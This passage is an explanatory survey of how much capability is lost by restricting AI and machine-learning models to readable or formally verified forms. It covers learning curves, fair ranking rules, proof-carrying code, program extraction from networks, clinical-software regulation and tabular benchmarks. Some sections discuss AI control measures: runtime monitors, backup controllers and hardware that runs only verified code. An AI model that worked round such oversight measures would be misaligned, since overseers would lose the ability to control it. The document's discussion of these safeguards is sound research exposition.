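The noisier the outcome, the more data a flexible model needs to overtake a simple one. Suppose a short formula has 10 weights and cannot express 2.5% of the predictable variation in an outcome, while a flexible model has 100 weights and can express all of it. Each estimated weight again adds roughly 1/n of the noise variance to the squared error. When noise makes up 20% of the outcome's variance, the error is about 2% + 10 × 20%/n for the short formula and 100 × 20%/n for the flexible model. When noise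 makes up 80%, the error is about 0.5% + 10 × 80%/n for the short formula and 100 × 80%/n for the flexible model. The table shows these errors as percentages of the outcome's variance, excluding the noise itself.

| Cases | Low noise: short formula | Low noise: flexible model | High noise: short formula | High noise: flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 16.0 |
| 900 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
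| 5,000 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 14,400 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The curves cross at 900 cases with low noise and at 14,400 with high noise. The loss from using the short formula then levels off, at 2% of the variance in one task and 0.5% in the other. It can grow further only if more data let a larger model fit patterns that the first flexible model did not, and it can never exceed the predictable part of the outcome.

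Real data show the same pattern. In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) compared logistic regression with trees that could grow with the data, including averages of many trees, on 36 data sets with varying numbers of training cases. The two methods' learning curves crossed on 15 of the sets. The trees became more accurate than logistic regression at about 10,000 cases on one set, but needed more than 100,000 on a set of patent records.

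Perlich and colleagues also sorted the data sets by how well the best model could tell the two outcomes apart. Where the best AUC was above 0.8, trees had the higher AUC in 17 of 21 sets and regression in 2. Among the noisier sets, regression won 8 of the 10 in which the methods clearly differed. Which method won also depended heavily on sample size. Trees won on accuracy in 22 sets and lost in 1 when the sizes were chosen to suit them, but won in 8 and lost in 14 when the sizes were chosen to suit regression. An earlier study whose results favoured regression had used an average of about 900 training cases per data set.

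Low noise also helps flexible models by allowing a tighter bound on their estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues note that this bound usually shrinks with √(C/n), where C measures how many patterns a set of models can fit and n is the number of cases. When the best model in the set makes almost no errors, the bound can shrink with C/n instead. With 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants, a flexible set with C = 100 that can fit the task almost perfectly has a bound of 0.01. If a simple set with C = 10 can't fit the task that well, its bound is about 0.03, so its smaller size no longer gives it an advantage.

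A readable rule may also be too hard to find, even when a perfect one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss rules with three alternatives, such as "treat if A and B, or C and D, or E and F". If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no fast method can reliably find rules of this form. Every such rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "u or v or w", and a program can learn that list quickly. It starts with every possible condition of that kind, 64,000 of them for 20 yes-or-no facts, and strikes out any that a positive case violates. The surviving list predicts well, but it may be far too long to read, and learning it takes many more cases than the short rule would need in principle. A builder who has plenty of data and doesn't need a readable rule can use this method.

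### Simple rules that rank people

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that simplicity can cost fairness as well as accuracy. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018), they consider a college or employer that ranks applicants and admits them from the top. An applicant's true value depends on a set of features and not on whether the applicant belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. They make three main assumptions:

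- The higher the value, the more the advantaged group outnumbers the disadvantaged one among applicants with that value.
- No two different sets of applicants have the same average value by coincidence.
- A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does, and scores each cell by its true average.

They prove that for every such rule, another rule does at least as well at every admission rate, both on the average value of those admitted and on the share who come from the disadvantaged group. At some admission rate, the other rule does strictly better on both.

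The improvement can be small, as adding numbers to one of their examples shows. Suppose 1,000 applicants, half from an advantaged group and half from a disadvantaged one, take two tests, and only those who pass both are strong. In the advantaged group, 90% pass the first test and 80% pass the second. In the disadvantaged group, 10% pass the first and 20% pass the second. Within each group, results on the two tests are independent. The college has 250 places and breaks ties at random.

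| Ranking rule | Strong applicants admitted | Disadvantaged applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| First test only | 185 | 25 |
| First test, but disadvantaged applicants who passed both go first | 186 | 30 |
| First test, then group membership | 200 | 0 |
| Both tests | 250 | 7 |

The rule in the second row admits only about one more strong applicant and five more disadvantaged ones than the rule in the first. With 500 places, there would be no gain. The third row illustrates another of their theorems. If the college ignores the second test, it can admit stronger applicants by favouring the advantaged group. It would not have this incentive if it used both tests.

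The fourth row shows why the theorem is not a general argument for the most accurate model. Using both tests admits far more strong applicants than the simple rule does, but fewer disadvantaged ones. The improved rule fits in one sentence, so it isn't hard to read, but it falls outside the paper's definition of simple because the applicants left over do not form a cell of the required kind. It also uses group membership, which the law may forbid.

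Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that the true values are known, so their result covers the representation gap but not errors from small samples. They leave open whether the result extends to linear formulas. It fails under a weaker assumption about disadvantage. In one of their examples, the disadvantaged group has a slightly lower average value (0.174 against 0.182), and there is a simple rule that no other rule improves in both respects.

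### Images, speech and the bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, building in human knowledge helped at first and then held systems back. General methods of search and learning overtook those systems as computing became cheaper. His examples include chess and Go, but speech and vision are the most relevant to readable rules. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical models beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Neural networks later did better still with even less built-in knowledge. In vision, learned networks replaced programs written to look for edges and simple solid shapes.

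Sutton gives no error rates, but Breiman reports some for handwritten digits, each a grid of 256 grey pixels. The single tree misread 17.1% of them, the forest 6.2%, a neural network designed for the task 5.1%, and a support vector machine 4.1%. The support vector machine's rule was linear, but it applied to every product of up to four pixels, and there are more than 180 million of these, so a person can't always read a rule just because it is linear.

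Sutton's history is indirect evidence about how much capability is lost by restricting policies to readable forms. He picked the cases, and he criticizes knowledge that people put in by hand, which is different from readability. A decision tree learned from data can be readable without containing any such knowledge. The two are related, however, because people can only read a rule if they understand its terms. Edges and speech sounds are terms people understand, and systems that learned their own terms outperformed systems built on these.

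One reply is that a readable rule can use learned features as inputs. A neural network could turn a medical scan into a few named findings, such as "a mass is present" and "its edge is irregular", and a scorecard could add up points for them. Hoadley described his scorecard similarly, as a neural network whose hidden units were the quantities his company had defined.

People defined Hoadley's quantities, so a reader could trace a score back to the bills and payments. With the scan, however, a reader can check how the findings combine but not how the network arrived at "irregular". It might be responding to a mark left by one hospital's scanner. Doctors can compare its findings with their own on a sample of scans, but that only tests its behaviour on those scans and doesn't show how it works. The point score also loses any useful information in the scan that the list of findings doesn't cover.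 Letting the network learn its own features would avoid that loss, but the score would then be a weighted sum of unnamed features, which is how an ordinary image classifier already produces its answer.

### What this view predicts for control

On this view, readable policies should lose most in control tasks with raw inputs, plentiful data and little noise. Simulators often meet the last two conditions, because they can generate as many episodes as the computing budget allows and many have little randomness. Even then, there may be no loss if the best policy is simple. Lunar Lander supplies eight meaningful numbers instead of an image, and a tree with eight leaves matched the network. But a driving policy limited to a short tree should lose far more if it receives camera pixels than if it receives the position and speed of every nearby car. With pixels, the loss should also grow as the network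 it is compared with trains on more episodes.

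## The view that safety justifies the loss

A readable driving policy that works from camera pixels may drive much worse than a network and still be the better choice, because a crash does far more harm than a slow journey. On this view, the loss can be large as long as it is smaller than the harm the restriction prevents.

### When a restriction pays

Let p_U be the chance that the best unrestricted system fails badly, and p_R the same chance for the restricted system. Let H be the harm a failure does, and V the value lost because the restricted system performs worse when nothing goes wrong. The restriction pays if:

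(p_U − p_R) × H > V

V must exclude the harm from failures, or that harm would be counted twice. A return that already includes a penalty for crashing therefore can't serve as V.

Suppose a neural network that runs a chemical plant saves £10 million a year and a readable controller saves £8 million, so V is £2 million. The table uses invented failure rates to show how easily the answer flips.

| Yearly chance of a major accident, network | Same chance, readable controller | Harm | Expected harm avoided per year | Does the restriction pay? |
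|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | £5 billion | £4 million | Yes |
| 10 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | £500 million | £0.4 million | No |
| 10 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 | £5 billion | £1 million | No |
| 10 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 | £5 billion | −£1 million | No |

With the failure rates in the top row, the restriction breaks even at a harm of £2.5 billion. In the bottom row, the readable controller is so much weaker that it causes more accidents than the network, so the plant loses both performance and safety.

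The fall in failure probability is the hardest of these numbers to obtain. To be 95% confident that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 years, an operator needs about 3,000 plant-years without a failure, and conditions must stay the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a self-driving car's safety record may stop being a good guide once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. It calls for guarantees based on an understanding of the system, and compares AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

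### Replacing networks with proven code

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make one of the strictest proposals in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost everything, should be deployed only as proof-carrying code. Such code comes with a formal proof that it meets stated requirements, and powerful hardware would run nothing else.

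An AI could discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof, but people would keep control of the requirements and the program that checks proofs. Finding a proof can require searching an enormous number of candidates, but checking one is quick. One widely used checker is 300 lines of Python. People would therefore need to understand the requirements and the checker, but not the AI's code.

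Tegmark and Omohundro expect that these deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They also expect no "performance hit". In their account, networks are powerful because they are easy to train. Small changes to a network's numbers change its error smoothly, so training can improve it step by step, whereas a search through all possible Python programs can't proceed this way. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code should be able to run it just as well.

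This amounts to claiming that the representation gap is close to zero and that training a network first can close the search gap. It assumes that the network has learned something compact. A programmer can write out any network as code, one multiplication at a time, but the result is no easier to verify than the network.

Even if the cost turns out to be high, Tegmark and Omohundro would still pay it. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The world economy produces about $105 trillion a year, so even if we value avoiding extinction at only one year of output, which is surely too low, cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth about $1 trillion.

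The case then depends on whether proofs would reduce the probability by that much and whether methods that sacrifice less capability could do the same. Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. They infer that if a computer can't be proved safe, there must be a way to violate its safety, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find. This inference holds for a fully described machine with finitely many states, but the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one is not evidence of a flaw. Omohundro was still arguing for this approach in a February 2026 seminar talk, *Provable AI Safety*.

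### Extracting a program from a trained network

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest training a network and then using other software to work out what it has learned and rewrite it as code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested this idea on small problems. Tegmark was one of the authors. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the smallest network that solves the task perfectly. The network reads a list one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next.
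2. Rewrite the network in a simpler but equivalent form, and round any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the values that the memory takes into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that give the next label and the output, and write them as a Python program.

In a network trained to add binary numbers, the memory formed four clusters, which corresponded to two bits: the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. The extracted program adds column by column and carries, as children learn to do on paper. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, although the proof took manual work.

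The extraction method produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 with examples and three attempts per task. Extraction solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43.

All 30 failures belong to the search gap. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn, so each of the 62 networks was perfectly accurate. The tasks also have short solutions, so the representation gap was zero. One of the failed tasks, reporting the largest number seen so far, takes one line of Python. In some cases the memory held continuous values instead of distinct clusters, so the method had nothing to label. The networks were tiny, with memories of at most 81 numbers.

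An extracted program can also be correct but hard to read. For the task of adding the last five numbers, the method without its simplification step produced a program full of unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. With that step, it produced a program that stored the last five numbers and added them.

Researchers have identified parts of what larger networks compute. A 2024 paper listed in Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* found evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Knowing that a network looks ahead is still far from having a program that could replace it.

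Tegmark and Omohundro also suggested having a language model write the code directly, and progress on this has been faster. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Few people could check a program that long by reading it, so it would need a proof or some other machine check.

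### Checking the plan instead of the policy

Dalrymple and colleagues' "guaranteed safe AI" approach allows the AI system itself to stay opaque but adds three other parts. A world model describes what would happen after each action. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI system, or a plan it has produced, meets the specification, or puts a bound on the probability that it fails to.

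Outsiders must be able to audit the specification and the proof, and ideally the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and reserve the top grade for proofs that people can read. They consider grade 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the checker.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not require the policy itself to be readable, mainly because the world can be simpler than a good policy for acting in it. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Requiring a readable world model may therefore reduce capability less than requiring a readable policy, although they call this an empirical question whose answer could vary by domain.

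This approach has its own drawbacks. A model of human behaviour probably can't be both readable and accurate, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring safety for all of them. A car that has to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians do will brake more often than one that predicts them well. The world model can also be wrong. If its chance of error is at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of being safe in reality. For 1,000 steps, this minimum is about 90% if ε is 1 in 10,000 and 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000.

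Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also recommend monitoring the system as it runs and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready to take over. These measures can be better than a readable policy, even where one is worth having. Suppose a monitor and backup for the chemical plant's network cost £0.2 million a year and reduce the chance of an accident to 3 in 10,000. If an accident would cause £5 billion of harm, the net gain is £3.3 million a year, compared with £2 million for the readable controller.

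The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple led for almost three years. In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to fund a team developing specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann had taken over the programme by the end of April 2026 (ARIA, 2026).

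Ammann's plan moves the £18 million set aside for that work to verification tools, with cybersecurity as their first application. An earlier US military programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The plan allows neural controllers, and Ammann seeks certificates that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling as the system settles into a stable state.

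### Building from parts with clear meanings

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would change how developers build AI. In written evidence to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he describes "well-founded AI", in which every component has a defined meaning and engineers can derive the properties of the whole system from the components and how they fit together. A reviewer would check the components and the connections between them.

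Russell's slides for a 2023 talk, *Safe AI*, include a short program for detecting people who run many fake accounts. It assumes, in separate lines, that an honest person has a single login and that two accounts with the same dishonest owner recommend each other in 99% of their transactions. A reader can dispute each assumption separately, which isn't possible with the weights of a neural network.

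Russell accepts that safety rules may keep some systems off the market. In the Senate evidence, he says that providers should have to show that their systems meet safety criteria before selling them, and adds, "If that's not possible, so be it."

He also questions how capable opaque systems really are. In one Go match, an amateur rated about 2,300 gave a program rated about 5,200 a nine-stone advantage and still won. For comparison, the human champion is rated about 3,800. The amateur used an unusual style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent. If standard tests overstate how well networks cope with unfamiliar situations, they also overstate the restriction loss. But one exploitable weakness doesn't show that a readable program would play better overall.

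Well-founded systems might keep some learned parts. Russell points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world Go champion in 2017, was a traditional search program in which neural networks chose moves to explore and evaluated positions. A reader can follow the search in such a system, but not the evaluations it relies on.

Russell has kept to this position. In July 2025, he told Jin (2025) that developers should put safety ahead of building ever more advanced black boxes (*AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*). *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, Stellar Moments' summary of a January 2026 webinar, reports that he compared developers to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and can't explain why the birds keep eating the passengers. Schmidt Sciences, which supports his work on readable probabilistic programs, calls that work an "alternative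 bet" to deep learning. But Russell told the Senate that developers were unlikely to abandon large language models soon, because investors were putting billions of dollars into them every month.

The AI company Conjecture made a related proposal in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which sets the goal of "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Under this proposal, people must be able to check the limits of what a system can do. Conjecture kept most of the technical details private because other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems. One reader objected that a separate line of research like this would matter only if Conjecture was "extraordinarily successful". In August 2026, Conjecture's website still described systems built from components for specific tasks, with sparing use of language models. Neither the proposal nor the website estimates how much capability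 would be lost.

### A rule already in force

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to regulate software that advises doctors as a medical device, it considers whether they can check the advice. A 2016 law exempts some of this software from device regulation. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them. If software doesn't meet this condition, the FDA regulates it as a device. The FDA's current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026).

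The doctor must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, which need not include the source code. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that vendors state the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that using AI doesn't by itself bring software under regulation. But a point score makes the review requirement easier to meet, because a doctor can add up the points for a particular patient. A description of a neural network's performance in trials doesn't explain why it flagged that patient.

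A readable rule may still fail the test of independent review if there is no time to read it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, under the new guidance, software intended for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", and according to the National Law Review, it will also consider how automated the software is.

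Under the rule, a company can still sell an opaque model, but the model must meet the requirements for medical devices. The company can weigh the cost of meeting them against the value of better predictions.

### Objections and replies

Some critics think the hard part is defining safety, and that a readable policy or a proof does little to help with that. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model the consequences of the advice. A simpler measure of harm may work until a powerful system starts optimising for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

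They reply that some useful requirements are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. Safety can also be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone without defining what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in an image. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. That is true, but it doesn't make a proof of the wrong requirement more useful. A readable policy has an advantage here if readers can find faults that nobody had thought to forbid.

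Proofs also depend on assumptions about the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are reliable under the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. Their own example of a toxic molecule raises a more practical worry, because whether it harms people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

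Another objection is that weaker control can cause accidents, as in the bottom row of the chemical plant table. In aircraft collision avoidance, a real case, readable rules were less safe. Keeping the stronger controller and adding a simple backup avoids much of this problem, but the backup has to work in situations that the main system's world model did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore give the backup fewer requirements and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. A car's backup might only have to bring it to a safe stop, which is still difficult on a busy motorway.

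Competitors may also refuse to accept the cost. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant had to pay for only £1 billion of the £5 billion in harm. At the failure rates in the top row of the table, the readable controller saves the owner £0.8 million a year in expected liability but costs £2 million. The owner will choose the network, even though society as a whole would gain from the restriction.

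Dalrymple and colleagues expect this "safety tax" to fall over time, because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools for each new system. They also argue that rivals could check one another's proofs without trusting one another, much as countries verify compliance with nuclear treaties. Russell, like Tegmark and Omohundro, would enforce the rules through hardware that runs only software it can verify as safe. He thinks this may be feasible because very few companies can make advanced chips, but calls the switch "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

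The original plan for Safeguarded AI relied on wide agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified safeguards. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. The programme has turned to making software and critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would be useful even if other developers accept no restrictions on their systems.

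## How large the gap is in prediction from tabular data

A readable model that predicts as well as a neural network is worth using even without a safety argument. Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such models are common for tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per fact. Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. If the columns measure meaningful things and an analyst prepares them carefully, deep networks and large ensembles of trees often predict no better than logistic regression or a short rule list. Rudin had worked on problems in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not found a high-stakes one that needed a black box, a model too complicated for anyone to follow.

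Rudin's claim covers more than small rules. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form makes it useful to a person or respects known facts about the subject, such as that risk never falls as a dose rises. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and co-authors concede that limiting a model to very few items almost always makes it somewhat less accurate. The claim could therefore hold for an additive model with dozens of curves but not for a five-item score.

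### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Rudin's explanation relies on the Rashomon set, the models that are nearly as good as the best. Suppose an analyst can choose among 100,000 models, of which 1% are in the Rashomon set and 526 are simple. If the simple models are distributed at random, the chance that none of them is in the set is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If 5% of all models are in the set, 104 simple models are enough for the same confidence, and if only 0.1% are, 5,156 are needed.

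These figures come from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, who admit that the example is artificial because nobody picks simple models at random. Their more realistic theorem replaces the random scattering with three assumptions:

- Every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it.
- The error changes smoothly, by at most K for each unit of distance between two models.
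- The Rashomon set is large enough to have room around some of its members.

The simple neighbour's error is then at most Kδ higher than the complex model's. If K is 1 and δ is 0.01, any complex model whose error is within 0.01 of the lowest has a simple neighbour whose error is within 0.02 of the lowest. The number of simple models the Rashomon set must contain rises with the number of separate neighbourhoods that fit inside it.

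The assumption about neighbours is the hardest to satisfy. For functions made of flat steps on a fixed grid, which resemble decision trees, a standard bound on the distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of steps and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many steps, too many for a person to read. Trees that choose their own splits can do better, but are not guaranteed to. The smoothness assumption also fails for the percentage of wrong answers, because a tiny change in a score can flip an answer.

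Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to check. As an indirect test, they suggest running several standard algorithms on the same data. If very different algorithms score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort.

### How noise enters the argument

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, set out the steps behind Rudin's claim that noisy outcomes enlarge the Rashomon set:

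1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. A model that is wrong on 10% of cases will appear wrong on 26% if chance flips a fifth of the recorded outcomes. The variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Higher variance widens the difference between a model's error on its training cases and its error on new ones. The main term in their bound grows with the square root of the variance, so by about 46% in this example.
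3. An analyst who tests models on held-out cases notices the problem and switches to a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real data sets, this kind of testing favoured shallower trees.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, so an even simpler one may be among them. The share did grow in this way on 19 data sets, and the paper proves that it must for decision trees under certain assumptions.

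The share in the last step counts models that are close to the best one in the smaller, simpler class, but that best model could still be worse than the best one in the larger class. The argument therefore depends on the simpler class doing as well as the larger one on new cases, which becomes less likely as data accumulate.

### How computers find good scores

A good simple model can be hard to find even when one exists. A scorecard with 20 candidate items, each worth a whole number of points from −10 to 10, has about 3 × 10²⁶ possible versions.

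Jongbin Jung and colleagues proposed a recipe called select, regress and round, which needs only standard software. An analyst selects a few items that predict well together, fits a regression to them, rescales the weights so that the largest is a small whole number such as 3, and rounds the rest. Without rescaling, regression weights of 1.40, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45 would round to 1, 0, 0 and 0, which discards three items that together matter almost as much as the first. Rescaling before rounding gives 3, 1, 1 and 1.

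Rudin is sceptical of rounding, which in Rudin's experience tends to produce inaccurate scores, and prefers to search the whole-number weights directly. A method called SLIM looks for the score with the lowest sum of its error rate and a penalty for each item used. Its successor, RiskSLIM, produces probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers. It chooses the weights that minimise

(1/n) × Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × scoreᵢ)) + λ × (number of items used)

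Here n is the number of training cases, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened in case i and −1 if it did not. The first part is the usual loss for logistic regression. The penalty λ limits complexity, since an item is included only if it reduces the average loss by at least λ.

RiskSLIM's solver approximates the curved loss from below with flat surfaces, adding more wherever the approximation is too low. When the lower bound meets the best score found so far, the solver has proved that no better score exists. This can take a few minutes with a moderate number of columns, however many cases there are. A later method, FasterRisk, is faster but doesn't prove that its score is the best. It finds good weights without the whole-number restriction, swaps items to get alternatives that are nearly as good, and then rounds each set of weights at many scalings.

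RiskSLIM produced the score below, which predicts whether a person leaving prison will be arrested again within three years.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | 1 |
| A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
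|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with exactly two prior arrests, neither for violating a local ordinance, has 2 points and a predicted arrest risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record has 0 points and a predicted risk of 26.9%. The predicted risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − points)), so each extra point multiplies the predicted odds of arrest by about 2.7.

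The CORELS algorithm finds the rule list with the lowest sum of error rate and a penalty for each rule, and proves that no other list has a lower sum. It uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once, so it doesn't have to try every list. For additive models, a widely used method is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns one curve per column and a limited number of terms that each combine two columns. A reader can find each term's value for a particular case on a graph and add the values up.

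### Comparisons in criminal justice, credit and medicine

Evidence that simple models do well on tabular data goes back to 1993, when Robert Holte found that rules using a single column were accurate on most of the data sets researchers then commonly used. In 2006, the statistician David Hand argued that simple methods usually capture most of the achievable accuracy. He thought the gains from more sophisticated methods were often so small that problems such as changes in the population could outweigh them.

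Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 facts about a person. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find a rule list whose rates of true and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

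The short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 facts will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% of forms with five facts.

But matching COMPAS does not measure the restriction loss, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may be far from the best possible model. Rudin cites stronger evidence from comparisons with standard machine learning methods, some by Rudin's own team. These found roughly equal accuracy for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults from credit data and then explain it. An additive model that needed no separate explanation predicted defaults as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

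In medicine, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies in 2019 and found that machine learning outperformed logistic regression only in comparisons with a high risk of bias. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, take the review as a reason to design comparisons carefully, not as a general rule that linear models win. The median study reviewed had only about 1,250 patients, too few for a flexible model to show much advantage on noisy outcomes.

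### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks use stronger flexible models and often more data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten models identified which of 442,067 respondents to a 2022 US health survey had ever had a heart attack. Two were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many other tables. They take labelled rows as part of their input and predict the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

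With all 39 columns, every model had an AUC of about 0.89. Two of those columns, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, can be consequences of a heart attack, so a screening tool shouldn't rely on them. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. With the remaining 37 columns, the best foundation model scored 0.8440, the EBM 0.8430 and logistic regression 0.8405. Removing the two columns therefore changed AUC more than ten times as much as switching between these models did. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while the foundation model took 19 minutes.

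*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports similar results for additive models across 40 data sets, and also measures how much performance they lose when made smaller. The EBM had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, ahead of LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168), two black-box models that add up many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The paper's own more compact models scored 0.9105 and 0.9048, between 0.6 and 1.4 points lower than the other three (a point here is 0.01 of AUC). The EBM's lead came from the 16 synthetic data sets. On the 24 real ones, LightGBM was ahead by about 0.14 points.

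Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found a clearer loss in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They tuned four kinds of black box, including neural networks and random forests, and tested them on 20 random splits of each data set. On the eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with one smooth curve per column and 0.883 for a linear model. The additive model therefore misranked pairs of one positive and one negative case about 20% more often than the black boxes did, and the linear model about 41% more often. The loss compared with the best black box on each data set may be larger, because 0.917 is an average over all four kinds.

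Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining difference to interactions, which a sum of single-column curves can't express. If an outcome depends only on the product of two independent columns that are each centred on zero, neither column has any average effect, so both curves are flat. An EBM can include a term for that pair, which may be one reason EBMs did about as well as black boxes in the other two studies. Selbæk and Hammer also excluded data sets made up mostly of yes-or-no columns, on which curves have no advantage over a linear formula. Their 3.4-point loss for linear models is therefore probably higher than it would be for a typical questionnaire.

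*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports the largest losses. The scores below are macro F1, which measures how well a model finds the members of each class and avoids false alarms, averaged over the classes. A perfect model scores 1.

| Data set | Cases | Logistic regression | Single tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Bank customers leaving | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
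| High or low income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
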